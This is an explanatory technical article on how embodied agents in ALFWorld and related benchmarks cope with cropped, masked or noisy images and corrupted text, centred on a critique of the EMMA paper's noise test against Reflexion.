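# Testing embodied agents with cropped images and corrupted text

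## Embodied agents, their observations and the ALFWorld tasks

An embodied agent is a system that acts step by step in a physical or simulated world and sees the results of its actions. Examples include a household robot and a program that moves through a simulated kitchen by typing commands. An observation is the image or piece of text the agent receives at one step. Simulators usually deliver observations intact, but in a real house the lens may get dirty, someone may walk in front of the camera, or recognition software may output the wrong word. To test how an agent copes with such problems, researchers deliberately cut pieces out of images or swap words in texts and count how many tasks it still completes.

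*Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) claims, based on one such experiment, that agents working from images withstand noise better than agents working from text. The experiment used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that exist both as rendered rooms and as a matching text world. To judge the claim, readers need to know what each kind of agent receives before the images are cropped or the text is corrupted.

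### One task, step by step

Yang and colleagues illustrate ALFWorld with the simple chore of cleaning an apple and putting it in the fridge. In the text version, the agent starts in the middle of a kitchen with that goal and a short description of the room. The description lists a countertop 1, a diningtable 1, a sinkbasin 1, a fridge 1 and some numbered cabinets. It includes only furniture and fittings, which ALFWorld calls "receptacles" because objects lie in or on them, so the agent has to search for the apple.

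The agent types "go to countertop 1" and gets back a sentence listing a knife and a mug. It types "go to diningtable 1", and the reply includes an apple 1. It takes the apple, goes to the sink, types "clean apple 1 with sinkbasin 1", goes to the fridge, finds it closed, opens it and puts the apple inside. The agent takes eight actions in all and gets one short observation after each. The furniture in this example is invented, but the commands and replies follow the templates that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) wrote for *ALFWorld*. If the agent tries an action that can't work, such as cleaning an apple it isn't holding, the reply is "Nothing happens", with no reason given.

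In the rendered version, the agent receives a picture from its own viewpoint, such as one showing a table, some crockery and something round and red. It can still act by typing commands like "take apple 1 from diningtable 1", which a controller carries out. In the set-up of Shridhar and colleagues, "go to" starts a route planner, which uses a ready-made map of the room to issue the small movements (ahead, rotate left, look down) that take the agent there.

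The simulator determines success by checking the state of the world when the episode ends. *RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) defines this check as a set of goal conditions, each of which returns 1 or 0 for the final arrangement of objects. For the apple task, an apple must be clean and in the fridge. The agent may take any actions to achieve this, even opening every cabinet, provided that it finishes within the step limit, commonly 50. An unwashed apple in the fridge is a failure, although a second, more lenient measure gives partial credit for the conditions that are met.

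### State, observation and types of agent

The state is everything that is true of the world at a given moment. The observation is the part of the state, usually a small one, that reaches the agent. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, the agent stands at a closed microwave with a mug inside. All of this belongs to the state, but the observation includes only the fact that the microwave is closed. After the agent types "open microwave 1", one fact in the state changes (the microwave is now open), and the mug appears in the next observation.

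Researchers call such a setting partially observable. *PRISM* (Aissi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) describes it with two functions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the function T determines the next state, s′ = T(s, a). The function O determines what the agent observes in a given state, o = O(s). In the text world, the observation also depends on the last action, since it describes that action's effect. The agent never receives s itself, so it must work out where things are from the goal, the current observation and whatever it remembers of earlier steps. It needs that memory because each observation covers only its present location and latest action. *ACCORD* (2026) notes that ALFWorld never gives the agent a summary of the current state of the world.

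Agents differ in the form of their observations and in what they put out:

- An LLM agent runs on a large language model and receives its observations as text. Its output is also text, for example "go to cabinet 1".
- A VLM agent runs on a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as words, and receives its observations as images. In ALFWorld it types the same commands as an LLM agent.
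- A VLA model, short for vision-language-action model, turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. No typed command comes in between, and no controller fills in the details.

Some agents combine a vision-language model (VLM) with a language model. In PRISM, the VLM describes the image, and the language model queries it for details the goal requires, then picks the action. Because such a system receives its observations as images, it counts as a VLM agent when those observations are damaged.

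Xu and colleagues separate the planner, which decides what to do next, from the executor, which produces the robot's control signals. ALFWorld mostly tests planning, because its agents type commands instead of moving an arm. If a damaged picture leads a VLM agent to misjudge an apple's position by ten centimetres, the command "take apple 1" still works, but the same error could make a VLA model's gripper miss the apple. A good ALFWorld score is therefore weak evidence about models that must control a robot's movements directly.

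### How ALFWorld pairs rooms with text

Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld by combining two existing systems. ALFRED is a collection of household tasks set in a 3D simulator that renders rooms as images, and TextWorld is an engine for text games. For each ALFRED scene, they built a text game with the same objects, receptacles and goal, so that an agent can train in one version and be tested in the other. The simulator has 120 rooms, divided equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The tasks fall into six types.

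| Task type | What the agent must do | Unseen test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | Find an object and put it in a given place | 24 |
| Examine in Light | Pick up an object and switch on a lamp | 18 |
| Clean & Place | Wash an object in a sink or basin, then put it away | 31 |
| Heat & Place | Heat an object in the microwave, then put it away | 23 |
| Cool & Place | Cool an object in the fridge, then put it away | 21 |
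| Pick Two & Place | Find two objects of one kind and put both in a given place | 17 |

The apple task is a Clean & Place task. ALFWorld has 3,553 training tasks and two test sets. The 140 "seen" tasks take place in rooms from the training set, with the objects moved. The 134 "unseen" tasks take place in rooms the agent has never entered, and most published scores are for these. Each unseen task accounts for about three quarters of a percentage point, so a gap of two or three points between two agents is a difference of three or four tasks.

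The text half of ALFWorld involves no seeing at all. Shridhar and colleagues store each scene as a list of facts in a planning language called PDDL, and a text generator fills its sentence templates from that list. Yang and colleagues work in much the same way. They take the simulator's own records of which objects are in view, how these relate to each other, what the agent is carrying and where it stands, and convert the records into sentences. If the records place an apple on the table, the apple is in the sentence, every time. An LLM agent in ordinary ALFWorld never has to deal with a cup that some camera mistook for a mug. (A few ALFWorld agents read sentences made from an object detector's output, and there such mistakes do get in.)

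Aissi and colleagues call this perfect perception, and they note that the text also carries information the picture lacks, such as the numbers that distinguish one apple from another and the condition of objects hidden from view. Undamaged text and undamaged images are therefore unequal starting points. The VLM agent must find the apple among shadows and similar shapes even in an undamaged image, and it is trained on such images, while the LLM agent gets a correct list of objects. Replacing words at random adds errors to text that had none, and an agent trained or prompted on flawless sentences may have had no opportunity to learn that text can be wrong. That alone could produce a difference in robustness, regardless of the merits of images and text themselves.

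The two worlds also differ in ways unrelated to perception. For example, the agent can put a large pot into a small microwave in the text world, but may not be able to in the rendered one. Shridhar and colleagues measured the effect with an agent trained on text. It solved 35% of the unseen tasks in the text world but 26% in the rendered rooms, even with perfect object recognition and instant movement between places.

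### Random perturbation and its neighbours

A perturbation is a deliberate, random change to the observation that leaves the task and its success test unchanged. In the notation above, the agent receives N(o) instead of o, where N is a random operation, while the state s and the rule T stay the same. Suppose a crop removes the apple from the picture of the dining table. The apple is still on the table, so the command "take apple 1 from diningtable 1" succeeds if the agent types it.

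Adversarial attacks also alter what the agent receives, but the attacker chooses the alteration to do the most harm. Someone attacking the apple task would cut the apple out of every picture, whereas a random crop removes it only some of the time. Testers use random perturbation to estimate how well an agent does on average at a given level of damage, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Doing well on random crops is weak evidence that an agent can withstand an attack, because it can succeed on a thousand of them and still fail on one carefully computed patch of pixels.

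Changing an agent's instructions is a different test from degrading its observations. Shridhar and colleagues trained their agent on goals written from templates and then gave it goals written by people, which included 66 verbs and 189 nouns that don't appear in the templates (such as "chill", "rinse" and "washcloth"). Its success rate on unseen tasks in the rendered rooms fell from 10% to 3%. The agent could see the rooms as well as before but had trouble with the requests. Yang and colleagues also tested human-written instructions separately from noisy observations.

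The experimenter can also change the world without tampering with the observation or the instruction. The unseen rooms are a mild version of this, since their furniture is in different places. A harsher version makes actions fail.

In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested the same agents under several of these changes and found that the results can differ widely from one change to another. One agent, GiGPO-7B, is a seven-billion-parameter language model trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning. Under normal conditions, it solved 91.8% of the unseen tasks. It solved 64.9% when a false hint in the task description sent it to the wrong receptacle, and 87.3% when 30% of its manipulations silently failed. When every observation was emptied, so that the agent received no description of its surroundings, it still solved 74.6%.

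The list of possible actions that these agents receive at every step may explain the last figure. "Take apple 1 from diningtable 1" is on that list only if the apple is there, so the list repeats the facts in the observation. If a test perturbs the text observation but leaves the list intact, an agent that still performs well may simply be getting those facts from the list.

### How well agents do in 2026

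The best agents now solve nearly all ALFWorld tasks when their observations are text. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) reports 98.7% on the 134 test tasks and refers to a "saturated regime". Small open models can come close with training. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 96.1% for one with seven billion parameters. Models without special training do less well. In ACCORD, GPT-5-mini solved 77 of 109 unseen tasks with a standard prompt, and 85 when a second component tracked the state for it.

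Chen and Chen also showed that the text tasks can be solved with very little information. They wrote a fixed script that visits receptacles in order of how often each held the wanted kind of object in the training games. At each stop, it checks only whether the object is there. The script solved all 134 unseen tasks, in under ten steps on average, while the hand-written expert that comes with ALFWorld solves 90.3%. Shridhar and colleagues had found in 2020 that an agent acting with no feedback solved nothing, and took this to mean that memorised action sequences would not work. The script shows that a memorised search order is enough if the agent can also check for the object at each stop. In perturbation tests, most of the words in a text observation can therefore change without affecting success, as long as the object's name remains.

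Agents still find images harder than text, and their image scores vary a great deal with the set-up. RoboAgent, built on a three-billion-parameter model, solves 77.6% of the unseen tasks from images, against 94.0% from text. PRISM reaches 80%. In *GTR-Turbo*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) got only about 15% from a seven-billion-parameter model that learned by trial and error from images alone. They measured 42% for GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, while Xu and colleagues list it at 24%, a figure they take from earlier work. Such large gaps make image scores from different papers hard to compare.

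The 2023 experiment compared a VLM agent called EMMA with an LLM agent called Reflexion, both built on an earlier generation of models. Later agents have beaten Reflexion's score on undamaged text. EMMA's 82% on undamaged images is still slightly higher than the scores of RoboAgent and PRISM, though EMMA was trained with help from a teacher in the text world and PRISM was not. The 2026 image agents named here run on small open models, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the largest current models could do in the same rooms.

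## The experiment that cropped images and replaced words

The claim that VLM agents withstand noise better than LLM agents rests on one paragraph and one graph in a paper mainly about training. Yang and colleagues cropped the images given to their own agent, EMMA (Embodied Multi-Modal Agent), replaced words in the text given to Reflexion, and found that EMMA maintained its success rate better. The paper appeared at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, in 2024.

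### How EMMA turns an image into a command

At each step, EMMA receives the task instruction as text and its current view as an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Four components process them:

1. An image encoder converts the picture into a set of numerical vectors.
2. A second network, the Q-Former, condenses these into 32 vectors known as visual tokens.
3. A linear layer translates the visual tokens into the form in which the language model represents words.
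4. Vicuna-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, takes the translated tokens together with the instruction and writes a command, such as "open cabinet 1".

Yang and colleagues took the encoder, the Q-Former and the language model from an existing vision-language model, InstructBLIP. They froze all three and trained only the linear layer, so any skill at recognising objects in odd or partial pictures would come mostly from InstructBLIP's original training. InstructBLIP feeds the instruction to the Q-Former, but Yang and colleagues found that removing this input improved results. Without it, a given picture produces the same 32 tokens whether the task concerns an apple or a lamp.

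As defined in the paper, EMMA chooses each command using only the instruction and the current image. A badly cropped image at step five is therefore no longer part of its input at step six, although the command it led to may have changed the room.

### How a language model taught EMMA

In the first of two training stages, EMMA learned to copy demonstrations, a method called behaviour cloning. Yang and colleagues considered ALFWorld's own tasks too few to train on, so they had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model, write new instructions. ALFWorld's built-in planner, which has access to the location of every object, then carried them out. This produced 15,247 episodes with 178,585 image-text pairs, or about twelve per episode.

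An InstructBLIP agent trained solely to copy demonstrations from a planner with full knowledge solved only 22% of the unseen tasks. One likely reason is that the planner seldom makes mistakes, so the agent gets little practice at recovering from its own.

In the second stage, EMMA attempted tasks itself in the rendered rooms, and the text world replayed its actions. Text-davinci-003 first served as a critic, reading the text record of the attempt and writing feedback on what had gone wrong. It then served as an actor, using this feedback to give the command it would have chosen at each step. For example, if EMMA faces the dining table and types "take mug 1 from diningtable 1" when the task calls for an apple, the actor, which has a correct list of the objects on the table, outputs "take apple 1 from diningtable 1". EMMA then trains on both commands and the image it had at that moment.

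This approach combines two existing methods. DAgger collects an expert's advice on the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model to prefer one answer to another. For an observation o, the expert's command a* and EMMA's own command a, training minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [π(a*|o) / π_ref(a*|o)] − β log [π(a|o) / π_ref(a|o)] ).

π is the probability EMMA currently gives a command, and π_ref is the probability it gave that command after the first stage. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β, set to 0.1, controls how far EMMA may move from its earlier behaviour. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the expert's command and halves that of EMMA's own, the loss falls to about 0.63.

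EMMA trained for twelve rounds, with at most 30 steps per attempt, and finished at 82% on the unseen tasks. A version trained without the critic's feedback did clearly worse. Skipping the first stage lowered the score only slightly. With a more common loss, which rewards the expert's command without penalising EMMA's own, the agent learned faster at first but finished with a lower score.

The second stage may also affect the results of the noise test. If a cropped image causes a wrong command, EMMA is then in the kind of situation that twelve rounds of training prepared it to recover from.

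### Reflexion and the scores without noise

After a failed attempt at a task, a Reflexion agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and adds it to its prompt for the next attempt. The language model itself doesn't change. In an example that Yang and colleagues gave to EMMA's critic, an agent has to heat a mug. It carries the mug to a stove burner, then examines the burner again and again until the attempt ends. In its reflection, the agent writes that it was stuck in a loop and will try a different action next time.

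The retries make a large difference. Reflexion solved 91% of the unseen tasks, compared with 54% in the same comparison for ReAct, an LLM agent that writes down its reasoning between actions but carries no lessons from one attempt to the next.

EMMA's teacher is built much like Reflexion, with an actor, a critic and a memory for up to three pieces of feedback. In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues describe EMMA as more robust than "its LLM teacher", although the noise test compared it with Reflexion. The test therefore comes close to comparing a student that works from images with a teacher that works from text.

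The table gives the clean success rates of both agents and of EMAC+, the agent in the 2025 repetition.

| Task type | EMMA (images) | EMAC+ (images) | Reflexion (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Examine in Light | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Clean & Place | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Heat & Place | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Cool & Place | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Pick Two & Place | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
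| All 134 unseen tasks | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Average number of steps | 19.5 | 17.5 | 18.7 |

EMMA's score of 0.82 corresponds to about 110 solved tasks, and Reflexion's 0.91 to about 122. Most of the gap comes from the two task types that only require finding objects and putting them somewhere. The step averages appear to count a failed attempt as 30 steps, since agents that solved no tasks average exactly 30.

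The noise test compares one VLM agent, EMMA, with one LLM agent, Reflexion. Yang and colleagues had trained four other VLM agents on the demonstrations, but the best of them, InstructBLIP, solved only 22% of the tasks without noise, so its success rate could not fall far enough for a useful comparison. A difference between EMMA and Reflexion could therefore come from the use of images or text, or from any other difference between the two systems.

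### The noise test

Yang and colleagues suspected that Reflexion was ahead because the text world gave it exact descriptions, which a robot in a real house would not have. To check, they perturbed both agents' observations "at a specific noise rate" and raised that rate.

For EMMA, the researchers cropped a random part of the image, enlarged it to a set size and used it in place of the original. EMMA might receive a close-up of one corner of the dining table, with the apple inside or outside the frame. For Reflexion, they replaced random tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text observation with arbitrary others, so "you see an apple 1 and a mug 1" could become "you see an river 1 and a mug 1".

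According to Yang and colleagues, EMMA "remains significantly more robust" than Reflexion as the noise rate rises. The text gives no noise rates, success rates under noise or statistical test, so the graph is the only evidence for the size of the effect. In the CVPR version, the graph has the label "10x larger", which neither the caption nor the text explains. If the label compares success rates, Reflexion's was at most about 8% at that point, because EMMA's was 82% even without noise. If it compares drops in success rate, Reflexion could have dropped 50 percentage points while EMMA dropped five, which would leave Reflexion still solving about 40% of the tasks.

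The EMMA paper suggests that EMMA's advantage over Reflexion "could be attributed to" its image encoder filtering out visual noise, whereas Reflexion's language model has to process the corrupted text directly. The paper does not test this explanation. One test would be to compare the 32 visual tokens for whole and cropped versions of the same picture. If the encoder filters the noise, the tokens should stay nearly the same as long as the relevant object is in view. The encoder can't restore an object that has been cropped out, so filtering could explain at most part of EMMA's advantage.

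In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the template instructions with ones written by people. Reflexion fell from 91% to 78% and EMMA from 82% to 68%, an almost equal loss, while InstructBLIP fell from 22% to 1%. The human-written instructions were unfamiliar but made sense, whereas random token replacement can leave a sentence meaningless. Reflexion's weakness in the noise test therefore seems to be tied to corrupted text in particular rather than to any change in wording.

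### The 2025 repetition

In 2025 another group repeated the test with a new agent, EMAC+. It has the same components as EMMA, including the 32 visual tokens and the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna, and almost the same training settings. The main addition is a language-model planner that revises its plan when a step fails. In one example, the agent fails to take a spray bottle from a cabinet because the cabinet is closed, so the planner adds a step to open it.

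Without noise, EMAC+ solved 88% of the unseen tasks, by its developers' count. The scores for the six task types, weighted by the number of tasks in each, average only 86%, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. (The same calculation for EMMA and Reflexion gives their reported totals.)

The perturbations were also the same, with random crops for the VLM agents and random token replacement for Reflexion. The developers report that EMAC+ was much more stable than Reflexion and more resistant to noise than EMMA. They attribute the advantage over Reflexion to the image encoder, as Yang and colleagues did, and the advantage over EMMA to the planner. Again, the text gives no noise rates or success rates under noise.

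The second claim is hard to assess. EMAC+ starts about six percentage points above EMMA, so if noise cost both agents the same number of tasks, its curve would still lie above EMMA's at every noise rate. In the developers' examples, the planner also receives text feedback after each action, including a list of the objects in a cabinet. They don't say whether they perturbed this feedback. If they left it intact, EMAC+ could have used it to identify objects that the crop had removed.

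It is also unclear how much of the test was new. The developers mark EMMA's clean scores as taken from earlier work. They don't mark Reflexion's, but its clean scores and average step counts match those of Yang and colleagues to the last digit in every task type. Fresh runs of a language-model agent would normally differ a little. If the curves under noise were also reused, the 2025 graph adds one agent to the old result but doesn't independently confirm it.

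### Details missing from both accounts

Anyone who wanted to repeat either test would have to guess at several settings, and some of the guesses could change the outcome.

- **Meaning of the rate.** For images, the noise rate could be the share of the area that the crop removes or the share of each side. At 50%, the first leaves half of the picture and the second only a quarter. The rate could even be the share of steps at which any noise occurs.
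- **Replacement tokens.** "Arbitrary" tokens could come from the language model's whole vocabulary or from the words that ALFWorld uses. The first choice mostly produces obvious nonsense. The second can turn an apple into a mug, an error that Reflexion has no way to notice in the sentence itself.
- **Instruction and history.** Reflexion's prompt contains more than the latest observation. If the replacement also affected the task instruction, Reflexion may not have known what to look for, while EMMA's instruction, which isn't part of the image, stayed intact. If corrupted observations remained in the record of earlier steps, the damage built up over the episode.
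- **Fresh or fixed noise.** A new random crop at every step gives EMMA another chance to see the apple if it stays at the table. A crop that stays in the same position for the whole episode doesn't.
- **Retries under noise.** Reflexion needs several attempts to reach 91%. Neither account gives the number of attempts it had in the noise test, or says whether it wrote its reflections from corrupted text. With a single attempt, it would have started nearer to ReAct's 54%.
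- **Number of runs.** If an agent's true success rate is 50%, a single run on 134 tasks will land within about eight and a half points of it 95% of the time. Small gaps between two curves could easily be chance.

Yang and colleagues also don't say which language model Reflexion used or whether EMMA's training included cropped images. Their supplement contains the prompts, the training settings and the method for collecting demonstrations, but nothing on noise.

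The released code is of limited help. Yang, Zhou and colleagues list three released items in *EMMA*, the paper's code repository: the demonstration data, an InstructBLIP model trained on it, and the code for the second stage of training, which they offer "just for reference". The list includes neither the noise test nor the finished EMMA. The released model has 13 billion parameters instead of seven billion and has been through only the first stage of training.

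Yang and colleagues also warn that an exact reproduction may be impossible because OpenAI has deprecated text-davinci-003. They planned to train a new EMMA with a replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The EMAC+ paper also names text-davinci-003 as its expert, so repeating its test would present the same problem.

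## What cropping and masking take from an image

Yang and colleagues suggested that EMMA did well in the noise test because its image encoder filters out visual noise. That would reasonably explain how an agent copes with grain from a cheap camera sensor, but the test used crops, which remove part of the image instead of adding grain.

### Four kinds of damage

Suppose the VLM agent stands at the dining table, and its picture shows an apple between a plate and a mug. The table below lists four things a tester might do to that picture.

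| Perturbation | What the tester does | Surroundings | Scale and position | Fine detail | False content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop-and-resize | Cuts out a random part and enlarges it to the original size | Gone outside the cut | Both change | Survives inside the cut, slightly blurred | None |
| Masking (occlusion) | Covers part of the image with a flat colour | Mostly intact | Intact | Gone under the cover | A flat shape |
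| Pixel noise | Changes single pixels at random all over the image | Intact | Intact | Suffers everywhere | Random specks |
| Noise patches | Fills whole regions with random colours | Mostly intact | Intact | Gone in the patches | Random texture |

Unlike masking, crop-and-resize moves and enlarges the part of the image it keeps. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) accordingly class both cropping and rotation as geometric shifts and treat occlusion separately.

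The shape of a mask matters as well as its size. *Family Matters* (2025), a study of image models that keep adapting while in use, compares masking a single square block with masking pixels scattered at random. Masking scattered pixels keeps the general layout readable and usually leaves part of every object visible, whereas a block can cover an entire object, such as an apple.

The tester must also choose how to fill the masked areas. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) describes masks made of random patches on a 14 by 14 grid, single pixels, and cutouts shaped like real objects. In some versions, all the masked patches in an image share one random colour. In others, each patch has its own colour, so the mask adds noise that the model could mistake for things in the room.

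### Why "filtering" describes a crop badly

Filtering a picture separates the scene from something lying on top of it, such as pixel noise. Neighbouring pixels of a real apple have similar colours, so a program can average out the specks and recover most of the apple. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which tests robots whose surroundings change while they work, sensor noise lowered the robots' success rate, and a simple image-restoration step recovered part of the loss.

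Every object in a cropped image really is in the room, so there is nothing false to filter out. If an apple is still in the frame, the encoder receives an ordinary picture of it, somewhat larger than before and in a different place.

To handle crops, an encoder must recognise things at unfamiliar sizes and positions, which it may have learned to do from cropped training images. Enlarging a crop can even help if the original picture is larger than the encoder's input, because a small apple may then reach the encoder in more detail than it would in the full view.

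For a VLA model, however, a crop gives false information about where an object is. The apple is enlarged and displaced, so it looks closer than it is and seems to lie in another direction. This hardly matters for ALFWorld's typed commands, but it matters for a robot arm. *LIBERO plus* found that the performance of robot models drops sharply after minor changes of viewpoint.

### The geometry of a random crop

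Suppose a tester crops a square image to a smaller square whose sides are k times as long. The crop keeps k² of the area. If a noise rate of 0.3 means that the crop removes 30% of the area, then k = √0.7, or about 0.84. If it means that the crop removes 30% of each side's length, then k = 0.7, and only 49% of the area remains. For EMMA's images, which are 224 pixels wide, the kept squares would be about 187 and 157 pixels wide.

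The tester places the square uniformly at random, so its left edge x is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 − k. A point at horizontal position p stays in the frame if x ≤ p ≤ x + k. The image's central point is at p = 1/2. When k is at least 1/2, the left edge is at most 1 − k ≤ 1/2 and the right edge is at least k ≥ 1/2, so the centre always falls between them. The same holds vertically, so no crop can remove the central point as long as the kept side is at least half the original.

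Let k be the side of a randomly placed crop as a fraction of the image's side. When k is below 1/2, the crop keeps the image's centre with probability k/(1 − k) in each direction and (k/(1 − k))² in both. When k is 1/2, every crop keeps the centre point. As k increases further, the region that every crop keeps grows into a central square whose side is 2k − 1 of the image's side.

| Noise rate | Meaning | Kept side | Kept area | Area that no crop can remove | Chance that the centre stays |
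|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Area removed | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 100% |
| 0.3 | Side removed | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 100% |
| 0.5 | Area removed | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 100% |
| 0.5 | Side removed | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 (only the central point) | 100% |
| 0.7 | Area removed | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.7 | Side removed | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 18% |

An apple is wider than a point, so it needs a slightly larger crop. If it sits in the middle and takes up a fifth of the picture's width and height, the whole apple stays in every crop with k of at least 0.6.

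Cropping favours an agent that faces the object it needs. In ALFWorld, "go to" brings the agent to a receptacle, so an apple inside a microwave or on a small stand is often near the middle of the picture. At a rate of 0.3, no crop can remove an apple there, whether the rate refers to area or side length. A crop is much more likely to remove an apple at the far end of a long countertop. If the apple is at mid-height and a tenth of the way in from the left edge, it has a 61% chance of staying in the picture if the rate refers to area and a 33% chance if it refers to side length.

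A random crop keeps points near the middle of an image more often than points near the edges, though averaged over all positions, a point's chance of staying in the frame equals the fraction of the image kept. A mask of randomly chosen patches is equally likely to cover any position. If such a mask covers 30% of the image, an apple that lies within one patch disappears 30% of the time, even in the exact centre.

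EMMA's success rate could therefore have held up partly because most crops still contained the object. Seeing the object may be enough to succeed in ALFWorld, since Chen and Chen solved every unseen task with a script that checks one fact at each receptacle. Testers could check this by recording which crops contained the object and comparing success rates with and without it.

### How much of a picture a model can lose

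EMMA's encoder is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, tested how well such networks classify images with patches missing. They divided each of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 196 patches and turned a random selection black. Each image was 224 by 224 pixels. With half the patches black, a small transformer called DeiT-S classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet50, a network of similar size but an older, convolutional design, classified 0.1% correctly. Transformers of the DeiT family classified up to about 60% correctly with four fifths of the patches black, and the larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly with nine tenths black.

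Naseer and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the networks combine information. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, including to the black squares, while the later layers of a transformer concentrate on the patches that are still visible. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) also found that transformers did better when the occlusion was spread over the image, but the training method also affected the results.

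Naseer and colleagues also measured how much a network's internal summary of an image changes when patches are missing. This is close to the test still needed for the filtering explanation. For DeiT-B, the correlation between the summaries of the whole and the damaged image was 0.90 with a quarter of the patches missing, 0.77 with half and 0.56 with three quarters. For ResNet50, it was 0.32 with a quarter missing and 0.07 with three quarters. A transformer can thus give similar output for a whole and a damaged picture if not too much of the picture is missing.

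These results don't carry over directly to crops, because the patches that remain after masking are scattered across the whole picture. Masking 80% of the patches leaves 39 of them, while a crop that removes 80% of the area leaves one square of 100 by 100 pixels. The size of the object also matters. When half the patches are removed at random, an apple that fits into one patch disappears from about half the pictures, but an apple that covers nine patches disappears completely from only about one in 600.

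Current vision-language models tolerate masking too. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked seven open models whether a given object was in a picture. The models answered 94% to 98% correctly with the whole image, 85% to 89% with half of it black, and 76% to 81% with three quarters black. In a blank control, with no image at all, they scored 50% to 57%, where guessing gives about 50%.

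Six of the seven models did better with an even mix of image and random noise than with half the image black. When the mix was three quarters noise, all seven did worse than with three quarters of the image black, scoring between 54% and 75%. Two perturbations with the same nominal strength can therefore do very different amounts of harm, and which one does more can change as the strength rises.

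Lan and colleagues doubt that high scores on masked images show good vision. When they blacked out only the object in question, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered "yes" 94% of the time, down from 99%. When a black box also hid the object's outline and immediate surroundings, it answered "yes" 84% of the time. Molmo, another of the seven models, fell much further, from 94% to 67% and then 46%. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, the six models they tested still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. These answers evidently depend on what the rest of the scene makes likely. An embodied agent that guesses this way will sometimes be right, but it will also try to pick up objects that aren't there.

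The models seldom answered "unknown" when it was offered as a third choice. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of pictures that were three quarters noise but only 5% of those that were three quarters black. Most of the other models hardly used it in either case. Heavy noise does lead some models to answer "unknown", but a crop looks like an ordinary photograph and would probably get that answer even less often than a partly blackened picture.

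### Walking with a narrower view

An embodied agent may need the surroundings for more than recognising objects. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested agents that navigate simulated flats. In the PointNav task, the agent has GPS and a compass and must reach given coordinates. In ObjectNav, it must find a kind of object, such as a television, without GPS or a compass. One perturbation halved the camera's field of view from 79° to 39.5°.

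For an ordinary lens, the narrower view covers about 44% of the original width (tan 19.75° / tan 39.5°), or 19% of the area if the image is square. The change resembles a severe crop-and-resize that always keeps the centre, except that the simulator renders the narrower view afresh, so the image loses no sharpness.

Success fell from 98.8% to 42.5% in PointNav and from 31.1% to 9.8% in ObjectNav when cropping removed the edges of the view but kept the centre, presumably because the edges show the walls, door frames and furniture around the agent. In ALFWorld, a route planner moves the agent, so EMMA's results under cropping don't indicate how well an agent would do if it had to navigate by sight.

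Chattopadhyay and colleagues also applied the same kinds of damage to photographs, imitating the narrow view with a tight central crop. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 70% to 45% with the crop and to 8% with speckle noise. In PointNav, the narrow view did more harm than the noise. The agent solved 42% of its tasks with the narrow view and 67% with speckle noise. A perturbation's effect on object recognition is therefore a poor guide to its effect on an agent.

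Adding random crops, shifts and colour changes to the training images raised PointNav success under the narrow view from 42.5% to 71.7%. But it lowered success under spatter, which imitates dirt and water drops on the lens, from 34% to 24%.

Further training on the damaged images, with full feedback on the task, raised success to 92% under spatter and 97% under blur, but success under the narrow view reached only 73%. An agent can learn to handle dirt or blur if enough of the scene is still visible, but training can't restore the parts of the scene that fall outside the frame.

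These agents are several years old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *NavTrust* (2026) tested seven recent navigation methods with corrupted images, depth readings and instructions, and found that performance dropped substantially.

### Robots that lose sight of part of the task

Random masks don't show which part of an image an agent needs. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) examines this by hiding chosen parts of the view while a simulated robot arm works. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as picking up a bowl and placing it elsewhere. The arm has one camera watching the scene and another on its wrist. The test covers three VLA models and three world-action models, which also predict how the scene will develop. Some masks cover 25% to 100% of the target object or of the receptacle it belongs in. Others hide the gripper or the places where it touches the object or sets it down. Another test removes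 one camera's view and, in some runs, replaces it with a constant image or a copy of the other view.

The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Target object | Receptacle | Gripper or contact area | One camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (VLA) | 97 | 91 | 54 | 16 | 29 |
| π0 (VLA) | 93 | 81 | 88 | 72 | 28 |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 97 | 93 | 96 | 48 | 23 |
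| FastWAM (world-action) | 99 | 93 | 95 | 69 | 10 |
| LingBot-VA (world-action) | 97 | 85 | 97 | 70 | 21 |
| LaWAM (world-action) | 99 | 93 | 91 | 69 | 18 |

Hiding the object the robot was meant to pick up lowered performance by 4 to 12 percentage points. For every model, the most harmful close-range mask was the one over the gripper, which surprisingly did more harm than hiding the object.

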